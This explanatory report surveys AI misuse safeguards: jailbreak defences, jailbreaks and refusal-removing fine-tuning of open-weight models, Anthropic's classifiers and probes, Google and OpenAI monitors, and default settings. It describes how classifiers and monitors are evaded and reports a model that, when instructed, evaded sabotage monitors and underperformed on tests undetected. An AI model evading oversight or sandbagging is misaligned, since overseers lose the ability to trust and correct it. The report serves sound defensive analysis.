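| Paraphrasing | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The rise from 10 to 12 could easily be chance, but paraphrasing clearly didn't help Mistral-7B the way it seemed to help Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers scored answers with a program that looked for stock refusal phrases but missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. In their wider test, at least 80 of the 472 attacks it counted as successful were really refusals, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B. The defences may therefore have stopped fewer real jailbreaks on that model than the table suggests. The researchers also didn't measure how many harmless requests the self-reminder made the models refuse.

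Added safeguards help less when the model itself is better trained. Guo and colleagues tried repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's message, along with several other measures. Some of these made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. With the trained version, the gains were small and the loss of ability was larger, and some measures made the model less robust.

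Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, looked at why defences of this sort fail. They tested six defences that inspect or alter the input, using six open-weight models and 100 jailbreak prompts already in public circulation. Most of the defences came from research on machine-generated attacks, which often append a string of gibberish to a request. A perplexity filter, for instance, measures how improbable the wording of a prompt is:

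PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and P is the probability that a reference model assigns to each token given those before it. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. About 90% of the strings from one well-known automated attack have a perplexity above 1,000. A jailbreak written as a fluent story has about the same perplexity as any other story, and the filter detected nothing in 3,000 trials.

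The other defences had similar problems. Deleting text from the end of the prompt made no difference, because the harmful meaning was spread throughout. Randomly changing characters, which disrupts attacks that rely on gibberish, raised the attack success rate. Pratap and colleagues found that for a given kind of attack, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. Their prompts weren't tailored to the defences, so an attacker who tailored them would presumably do at least as well. A self-reminder is easy to add and worth trying, but a deployer should test it on its own model and on harmless requests before relying on it.

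### Open-weight models

Once a developer releases a model's weights, only the protection built into them remains. FAR.AI tested this protection in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports that the model blocked every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism.

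The researchers then used a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It took about 15 minutes of effort and worked unmodified on every harmful request they tried. Two further attacks took 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas some jailbreaks had sharply reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy.

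On a hosted service, a developer can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a classifier, and every user gets the change with their next request. Once the weights have been released, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it or delete the old copies. Attackers have good reason to keep those copies, and the jailbreak will work for as long as anyone has them. This limitation doesn't excuse the result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because DeepSeek could have tested the new model against a public jailbreak for its predecessor before releasing the weights.

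An attacker who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports doing this to Llama 3 models with 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The researchers measured the effect by multiplying a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. For example, a hypothetical model with 70% accuracy that complies with 5% of requests scores 0.035, and if fine-tuning raises compliance to 95%, the score rises to 0.665. The gap between the scores before and after fine-tuning widened as the models got larger, because larger models were more accurate on the biology questions. Even when refusal training is equally good, removing it therefore makes more dangerous ability available in a larger model.

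Hosted models are vulnerable too if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) extended the same kind of attack to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The host can at least inspect the training data customers submit, or withdraw the service.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals harder to remove. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the starting parameters so that the model remains safe after the simulated attack and keeps its ordinary abilities. The method's main limit is the range of attacks the developer can practically simulate. A real attacker can fine-tune for longer or in a different way, and can try as often as they like without anyone noticing. The training may still make misuse harder, but a model that resists harmful fine-tuning could also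 resist legitimate fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model. Fine-tuning on 51 examples, which can be enough to remove a habit of refusing, can't supply a body of knowledge that the model never acquired. AISI's early evidence on filtering training data was encouraging, and in October 2026 Moonshot applied the idea to a large open-weight release. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company said it had removed cyber-related data from the text and reinforcement-learning exercises used to develop Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. It said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

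AISI's tests cast doubt on how much this achieved. Martin (2026) reported the results in December in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. AISI had Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 attack simulated corporate networks with no human defenders. On a small network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two of ten. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Neither model broke into the hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but they show that Kimi could still carry out an attack of this kind from start to finish.

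The timing of Moonshot's data removal may partly explain this. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. If so, filtering the later material couldn't remove what the base model had already learned. Maier also notes that Moonshot had specifically measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Breaking into a network also requires programming and planning skills, which Moonshot deliberately kept. No version with the cyber data left in is public, so nobody outside the company can say how much more capable that version would have been.

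Filtering training data probably works better for specialised facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, than for skills that build on ordinary programming. Someone can still supply the missing facts by pasting them into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering also takes the same knowledge away from defenders.

FAR.AI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but according to Martin, the model refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, and the testers didn't need to jailbreak it. The framing of the tasks probably explains the difference. FAR.AI asked for help with attacks, whereas AISI had the model work on a network step by step, and refusal training on harmful questions may not carry over to that setting.

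### The case for open release

Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That argument has gained force as hosted models block more security work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reported that when OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used open-weight models in its defence. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* (2026) was sceptical of leading developers that portray open models as dangerous and their own guarded models as protection against them. Open weights also make independent safety research possible. Ri and colleagues could discover how early models decide to refuse only because they could read the models' activations.

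The risk of a release depends on what it adds to the models people can already download. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and US evaluation in July 2026, Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits, while leading US models succeeded on 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 therefore gave attackers much less than those models could have given them without safeguards. But on a set of cyber tasks, AISI found that leading open models matched closed ones released only four or five months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Martin cites a British government assessment that open models will probably gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

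Releasing another model no more capable than existing open models therefore changes little for attackers, and defenders benefit from the added choice. The first open release at a new capability level matters much more because nobody can reverse it. Moonshot's stated aim follows this reasoning, but acting on it requires a developer to know how capable its model is before publishing the weights.

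## Classifiers that watch requests and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much checking requests and answers can add to a model's own refusals. Sharma and colleagues tested several set-ups on a random sample of the prompts that paid testers had used against an early version of the classifiers. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. The rate was probably this low because many testers had reworded their questions until little harm was left in them. Safety training lowered it only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

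Anthropic has since changed the design several times, partly to close gaps that attackers found and partly because the first version was expensive to run.

### From written rules to training data

The process starts with the written list of permitted and forbidden topics, known as a constitution. Anthropic gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests covering every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. A second model removes any refusals.

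Real attackers don't phrase requests so neatly, so the researchers translate and paraphrase the examples, vary the system prompts and rewrite some requests in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They then add harmless material from outside contractors and fine-tune a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

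When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting and labelling real ones. The list of permitted topics is as important as the list of forbidden ones, because it is used to train the classifier to accept requests such as a chemistry student's homework. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection at a fixed rate of false positives. Generated examples may differ from what people ask, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the training data more like real traffic.

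Instead of training classifiers, a developer could prompt a large model to judge each exchange. Sharma and colleagues tried three versions of this approach with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the three, refused less real traffic and cost less to run.

### The first system

In the first generation, one classifier read the request and another read the answer. The output classifier never received the request and couldn't interpret a coded answer, so the input classifier also blocked attempts to set up a code for the reply. The output classifier scored the answer token by token. During training, the researchers gradually shifted each score towards the highest score so far, because the system can't undo a decision to stop an answer.

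The best-known results for this generation come from two different systems. The prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack by paid testers, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for anyone to deploy it. The practical version needed 23.7% more computing and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic noted wasn't statistically significant. The researchers tested this version only with automated attacks, and only on chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader list of weapons topics, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

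In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants attacked a version of the system that covered only chemical weapons. None of them got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four did in the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. The participants had some advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

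### Reading the answer together with its request

Classifiers that check requests and answers separately can miss some attacks. An attacker can scatter a harmful request across innocent-looking text, so that it looks harmless until the model puts the pieces together. An attacker can also have the model refer to dangerous chemicals by harmless names. The answer then looks harmless to the output classifier, which doesn't receive the request that defines those names.

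Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that led to it. It scores the request first, then rescores the exchange every few tokens as the model writes. They didn't need a new training method, because their existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the whole exchange. But this classifier was larger than the old output classifier, and running it on every answer made the safeguards use about 50% more compute.

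The researchers compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions and each answer scored at least half as high for detail as one from an unprotected model. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

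### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier

A cascade saves money by running a cheap classifier on every exchange and an expensive one only on those the cheap one flags. The cheap classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users, because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. But an attack that the cheap classifier misses never reaches the expensive one, so Cunningham and colleagues set the cheap classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests.

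The cost is simple to work out. Suppose the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the first stage costs c, and the first stage passes on a fraction f of the traffic. The average cost per exchange is then c + f. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic:

0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43

The cascade therefore uses 43% as much compute as running the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of that compute (0.33 ÷ 0.43) because it processes all the traffic. Halving the share of traffic passed to the second stage would lower the total only from 43% to 38%, whereas a first stage that used no compute would lower it to 10%.

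The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Only part of that saving came from the cascade, since an updated second-stage classifier cut compute threefold by itself.

Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, but none of their attacks got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of this system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. When a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, the result may therefore depend as much on the testers as on the system.

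### A probe on the model's activations

To make the first stage almost free, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe. The model computes activations for every token anyway, and the probe only has to combine them into a score:

p(harmful | x₁, …, xₜ) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far, and ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, taken from every layer of the model. W contains one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The logit, zₜ, is the weighted sum of the activations plus b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 3 becomes about 95%.

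A single odd word can produce a high score in a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits over a sliding window of the last M tokens, with M = 16:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σ zₜ₋ₖ, with k running from 0 to M − 1

Suppose one token has a logit of 12 and the 15 tokens before it each have a logit of −4. On its own, that token would seem almost certain to be harmful, but the average over all 16 tokens is −3, which is about a 5% probability of harm. In live use, the software replaces the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so that it has to store only one number.

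The training labels cause another difficulty. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge answers that are still in progress. Two answers might share a harmless opening before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%, since half the examples containing it have a harmful label. The researchers instead weighted the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

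L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The sum in the denominator runs over all scored positions s, so the weights add up to one. The highest-scoring positions get the most weight. The researchers set τ, which controls how concentrated the weight is on those positions, to 1.

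For example, in a harmful exchange with just two positions, a harmless opening with an averaged logit of −3 gets about 0.25% of the weight, and a dangerous passage with an averaged logit of 3 gets the rest. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, most of the penalty falls on whichever passage the probe scored as most dangerous, which is appropriate because one high score is enough to stop an answer in live use.

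The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. It outperformed the cascade's first-stage classifier, which uses little compute, and almost matched the classifier that uses more. The averaging and the weighting each improved detection, and they worked best together. However, the attacks were static and weren't designed to fool a probe. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the other classifiers did.

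Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The researchers tuned the weights in the average on the same data they used to report the result, which makes it look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

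### The combined system

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic. A separate classifier then examines those exchanges, and the decision uses both scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe score.

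With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives a total of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Because Opus 4 uses a lot of compute, this percentage is smaller than it would be for the less compute-intensive model behind the 23.7% figure.

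Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. The table compares all four designs. The last column gives the range of underlying rates consistent with each count.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
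| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify from the design. The improvement in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05% for the final one, but the two figures come from different traffic and from classifiers covering different topics. The drop is about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

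Anthropic's article also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that the system flagged during a month-long trial on real traffic. Some of the flagged queries presumably deserved blocking, so the rate of mistaken blocks should be lower. None of these figures applies to the cyber classifiers on Fable 5, which have a much larger safety margin and interrupt far more work.

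### What the vulnerability counts can support

Cunningham and colleagues report that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per query than a system with separate checks. That may be right, but the evidence is weak because testers found only two such vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. If testers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, the number they find follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval is then 0.010 to 0.032 vulnerabilities per thousand queries for the system with separate checks and 0.001 to 0.032 for the exchange classifier, so the second interval covers nearly all of the first.

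Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to test the difference directly. Testers found 15 vulnerabilities across the two systems. If both were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 by chance about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the final system against the older design gives about 15%.

Together, the three newer designs, which all judge answers alongside requests, had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older design, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that at least some of the newer designs improve on separate checks. It doesn't show which of the three is best, because only one vulnerability was found in the final system and a second would have doubled its rate.

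Anthropic also changed the testing conditions for the last two systems. It gave testers sample questions with grading guides, raised the top reward and replaced half of the target questions. Better-equipped testers would make the newer systems look worse than they are, while harder questions would make them look better. Discoveries also may not be independent, since someone who finds one weakness can often find a related one.

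Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the final system. The programme also found none for the two-stage cascade, but outside experts then did. The final system's result therefore shows that a universal jailbreak is hard to find, but doesn't rule one out.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output, but Google's results suggest some caution about that claim. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes Google has deployed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only the user's prompt.

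The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, but people also submit whole codebases. A probe that averages over all the tokens in such a prompt can easily miss one harmful request, because the request barely changes the average. Using only the highest-scoring token causes false alarms, since at least one of a million harmless tokens will probably score highly. One such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. For further tests, the researchers selected a design that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

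| Classifier | Long prompts containing an attack: missed | Long harmless prompts: flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories: missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that averages all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe that uses the highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the request | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The new design largely solved the problem with long prompts, without the 22-fold increase in training cost that came with training on them directly. It did little against disguised attacks. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed more than twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their probes differ from Anthropic's and cover cyberattacks instead of weapons, so the results don't apply directly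 to Anthropic's probes, but they show that a probe can perform well on one kind of traffic and badly on another.

Google's researchers also tested a cascade that relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a language model. When the language model handled about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either part alone, at around a fiftieth of the cost of using Gemini 2.5 Flash on everything. However, the uncertainty ranges were wide, and many overlapped. In Anthropic's final system, by contrast, a separate classifier examines every exchange that the probe flags, however high the probe's score.

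That result also depends on how the researchers weighted the errors. They counted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They counted a false positive on a harmless security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of short security questions that experts had labelled harmless, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%. Security professionals would probably have chosen different weights.

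### OpenAI's classifiers and reasoning monitors

OpenAI has also used a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second check, which uses more compute, runs only if it does. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter is easier to build and explain, but it sends even harmless conversations about biology to the second stage, and an attacker may get past it by disguising the subject.

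For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's activations to detect cyber abuse, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), so all three companies have adopted this kind of check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a layered monitor that checks relevant prompts and answers in real time for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from these classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. The card's jailbreak results cover only the model without its production safeguards, so they don't measure how much protection the classifiers add.

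With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also introduced a reasoning monitor for outside users. Its classifiers examine the conversation, the model's chain of thought and its actions. The monitor is mainly meant to detect an agent exceeding the user's instructions, for instance by deleting files or transferring sensitive data without permission. Unlike a jailbreak classifier, which mostly checks what the user is trying to obtain, it can detect a problem even when the user has asked for nothing wrong.

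The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance. If it detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. OpenAI also warned that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the API, the interface for other companies' software, stops.

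Protection also varies with how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to an older interface, Chat Completions, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. The monitor can send alerts about requests through the newer Responses API, but some of these carry no lasting conversation identifier, so it can't link them into one sequence of actions or pause the conversation automatically. A deployer that expects the monitor to stop a misbehaving agent therefore needs to know which interface its product uses.

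A reasoning monitor is useful only if the model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. It could also deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

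Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing. Someone who had jailbroken the model could give it the same instruction. Deployers therefore still need checks on requests, answers and actions that work even when the model's written reasoning looks harmless.

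## Choosing the default settings and who may change them

A classifier protects a product only if it is running, which usually depends on the default setting, the level of protection that applies unless someone changes it. Most people keep the default settings in their software, including many developers who build products on someone else's model. A hardware shop that adds an assistant to its website may never open the page that lists the filters, so its customers get whatever protection the model's supplier chose.

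A deployer soon notices when a default is too strict, because harmless requests fail. But a deployer that needs more protection than the default provides may not realise it until a customer posts a screenshot of a failure. This is a good argument for starting with strict defaults, but only up to a point, because a filter that blocks too much ordinary work gives deployers a reason to turn it off entirely.

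### Fixed limits, deployer filters and user settings

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, which no customer can modify or disable. Deployers can adjust other filters. For example, Google suggests that a company writing video game dialogue might allow more content that the filter rates as dangerous. Users usually control much less. In Anthropic's apps, people who use a Fable model can choose what happens after a classifier blocks a request, but they can't turn the classifier off.

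Asking who would suffer if someone loosened a control is a sensible way to assign it to one of these levels. The victims of a biological weapon have no say in a deployer's settings, so the developer should fix the limit on helping to build one. Rude dialogue mostly affects people who chose to play the game, so the game company can reasonably decide whether to allow it.

Deployers can have trouble finding out exactly what the fixed limits cover. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to its Gemini API, gives only child safety as an example. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the same family of models on Google Cloud, lists child sexual abuse material and personal data. Neither mentions a fixed filter for weapons or cyberattacks.

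### How the main services compare

| Service | What applies by default | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Fixed protections only; five adjustable filters, including one for jailbreaks, are off from Gemini 2.5 onwards | The adjustable filters are already off; nobody can change the fixed protections |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Fixed filters only; four adjustable filters are off from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards | As above |
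| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity, plus jailbreak detection on prompts | Customers can change thresholds; only approved customers can turn filters off |
| OpenAI's own services | Automated checks on biology and cybersecurity requests; a separate moderation tool is optional | Approved users, for cybersecurity work |
| Claude Fable models | Classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, AI development and attempts to copy the model | Nobody on Fable itself; vetted users can apply for other models with looser safeguards |

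Google and Microsoft have changed their default settings in opposite directions. Google's older PaLM API blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe, according to an earlier version of Google's *Safety settings*. Google now leaves the adjustable filters off because it considers the models themselves safe enough for most uses. Microsoft once left jailbreak detection off, according to its *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, but now turns it on for every text model.

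Google's choice is easier to defend for rude or sexual content than for jailbreaks, which are designed to get past the model's own training. A deployer whose product is open to anonymous users has good reason to turn the jailbreak filter on. The off setting on Google Cloud also returns no safety scores, so a deployer that keeps it can't use them to find out how much the filter would have caught.

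Different services base their thresholds on different measures. The Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching someone may be more likely to count as unsafe than one about a robot slashing someone, although the slashing is a worse injury. On Google Cloud, the API uses both probability and severity by default, while the web console uses probability alone. Microsoft's thresholds are based on severity.

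Microsoft's settings are also easy to misread. A low threshold is the strictest because it blocks content of low severity and above, while a high threshold blocks only the most severe content. But Microsoft's overview labels low "least restrictive" and high "most restrictive". A deployer that trusted the labels and chose high for safety would get the weakest filter short of turning it off. The filters also have gaps in language coverage, because Microsoft trained and tested the four main ones on only eight languages.

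Other suppliers have left more to the deployer. When Amazon launched Bedrock Guardrails in 2024, customers had to create a filter and attach it to a model for the filter to take effect. The French company Mistral launched its API with a safety prompt that was off unless developers turned it on.

### The same model in an app, an API and a cloud

When a classifier blocks a request to a Fable model in one of Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice. In the API, the deployer has to set up this switch, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains. Without that setup, a blocked request returns code 200, which normally means success, along with a field giving the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only the code could show the customer an empty answer. The Gemini API returns an error when a filter blocks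 something, which is harder to overlook.

Updates can also reach some services later than others. When Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, it changed its own apps and platform first, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. In the meantime, a biologist using the same model could have had a request blocked on one service and answered on another.

If an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on everything from that account, including requests unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. These checks can apply across products, so activity in Codex can trigger checks in ChatGPT.

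In the API, OpenAI can act against one of a deployer's users only if it can tell that deployer's users apart. It recommends, but doesn't require, that deployers send a safety identifier, which is a scrambled version of each user's name or email address. OpenAI can then block the individual, though it says it can't currently reverse such a block. If a deployer keeps the default and sends no identifier, one user's misuse is more likely to disrupt service for all the deployer's other users.

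For these reasons, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers assess safeguards for each major way of deploying a model instead of once per model. Testing Fable in Anthropic's app provides little evidence of how well safeguards would work in a deployment with different classifiers and no human review.

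### Settings for children and teenagers

To give minors safer defaults, a service has to know which users are minors. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, which turns on stricter content limits for the teenager and lets the parent set quiet hours or disable features such as image generation. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which uses an account's details and behaviour to estimate whether its owner is under 18. If it estimates that they are, ChatGPT applies the stricter settings. Adults mistaken for minors can verify their age.

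Like any classifier, an age prediction system has to trade missed cases against false alarms. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are under 18, and its system identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It protects 90 minors and misses 10, but it also restricts 45 adults, who make up a third of everyone it flags. Defaulting to the teenage settings in doubtful cases would protect more minors, but more adults would then have to hand over a selfie or an identity document to prove their age.

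Parental controls depend more on cooperation than on prediction. They protect only families that set them up, and a teenager can log out or open another account. There is little public evidence that either age prediction or parental controls reduce harm. The number of linked accounts wouldn't show whether the controls work, since the parents who link accounts may already be the more attentive ones. A useful study would report how often age prediction is wrong at each age and compare harmful conversations before and after the stricter settings apply.

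These protections are part of ChatGPT and don't automatically extend to products that other companies build on the same models. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells developers whose applications serve minors to follow separate guidance. A homework app therefore needs its own way of identifying children and its own settings for them.

### Grok's image editing

A permissive default can affect people who never agreed to it, as the Grok episode shows. In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy to use Grok, the model from its sister company xAI, to edit pictures that other people had posted. Users asked it to put real women, and in some cases children, into revealing clothes. The system allowed these requests without a jailbreak, and Grok often published the results in public replies.

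On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image features on its network to paying subscribers. Payment makes users easier to identify, but the restriction did not protect the people in the pictures, and the separate Grok app still offered the features without a subscription. On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers, which in effect turned a permissive default into a fixed limit.

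Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had already opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. The European Commission had followed on 26 January with an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to the network in the EU.

The user, the deployer and the developer could all have been content with the original setting, while the harm fell on a fourth person. Letting people opt out of having their pictures edited would have been a poor remedy, because most people would never have known to do it.

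### Handing blocked requests to a weaker model

By default, Fable passes blocked requests to a weaker model. This makes a large safety margin less disruptive, and an attacker gets only the help the weaker model would have given anyway. Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 for blocked cybersecurity requests and the newer Opus 5 for those in biology, chemistry and AI development, presumably because Opus 5 adds less risk in those three areas than in cybersecurity. Both models have their own safeguards, so they may also refuse.

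Anthropic blocks some requests outright, without giving an alternative answer. These include attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, because that reasoning could help a competitor train a copy of the model.

Fable's classifiers check all of the model's input, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a document can trigger a switch to the weaker model even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The app then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and the original text may then trigger the classifiers again. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation and they can edit the request.

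At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that Fable 5 refused before producing any output. To disrupt coordinated attacks, it now charges for those blocked over biology, AI development or attempts to copy the model. The charge looks like a weak deterrent. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 2,000 tokens costs two cents. Testers of Anthropic's older classifiers found about one serious weakness per 53,000 queries, and that many blocked requests of this size would cost about $1,060. Users also pay when their harmless requests are blocked by mistake, although Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where it says such mistakes are rarest.

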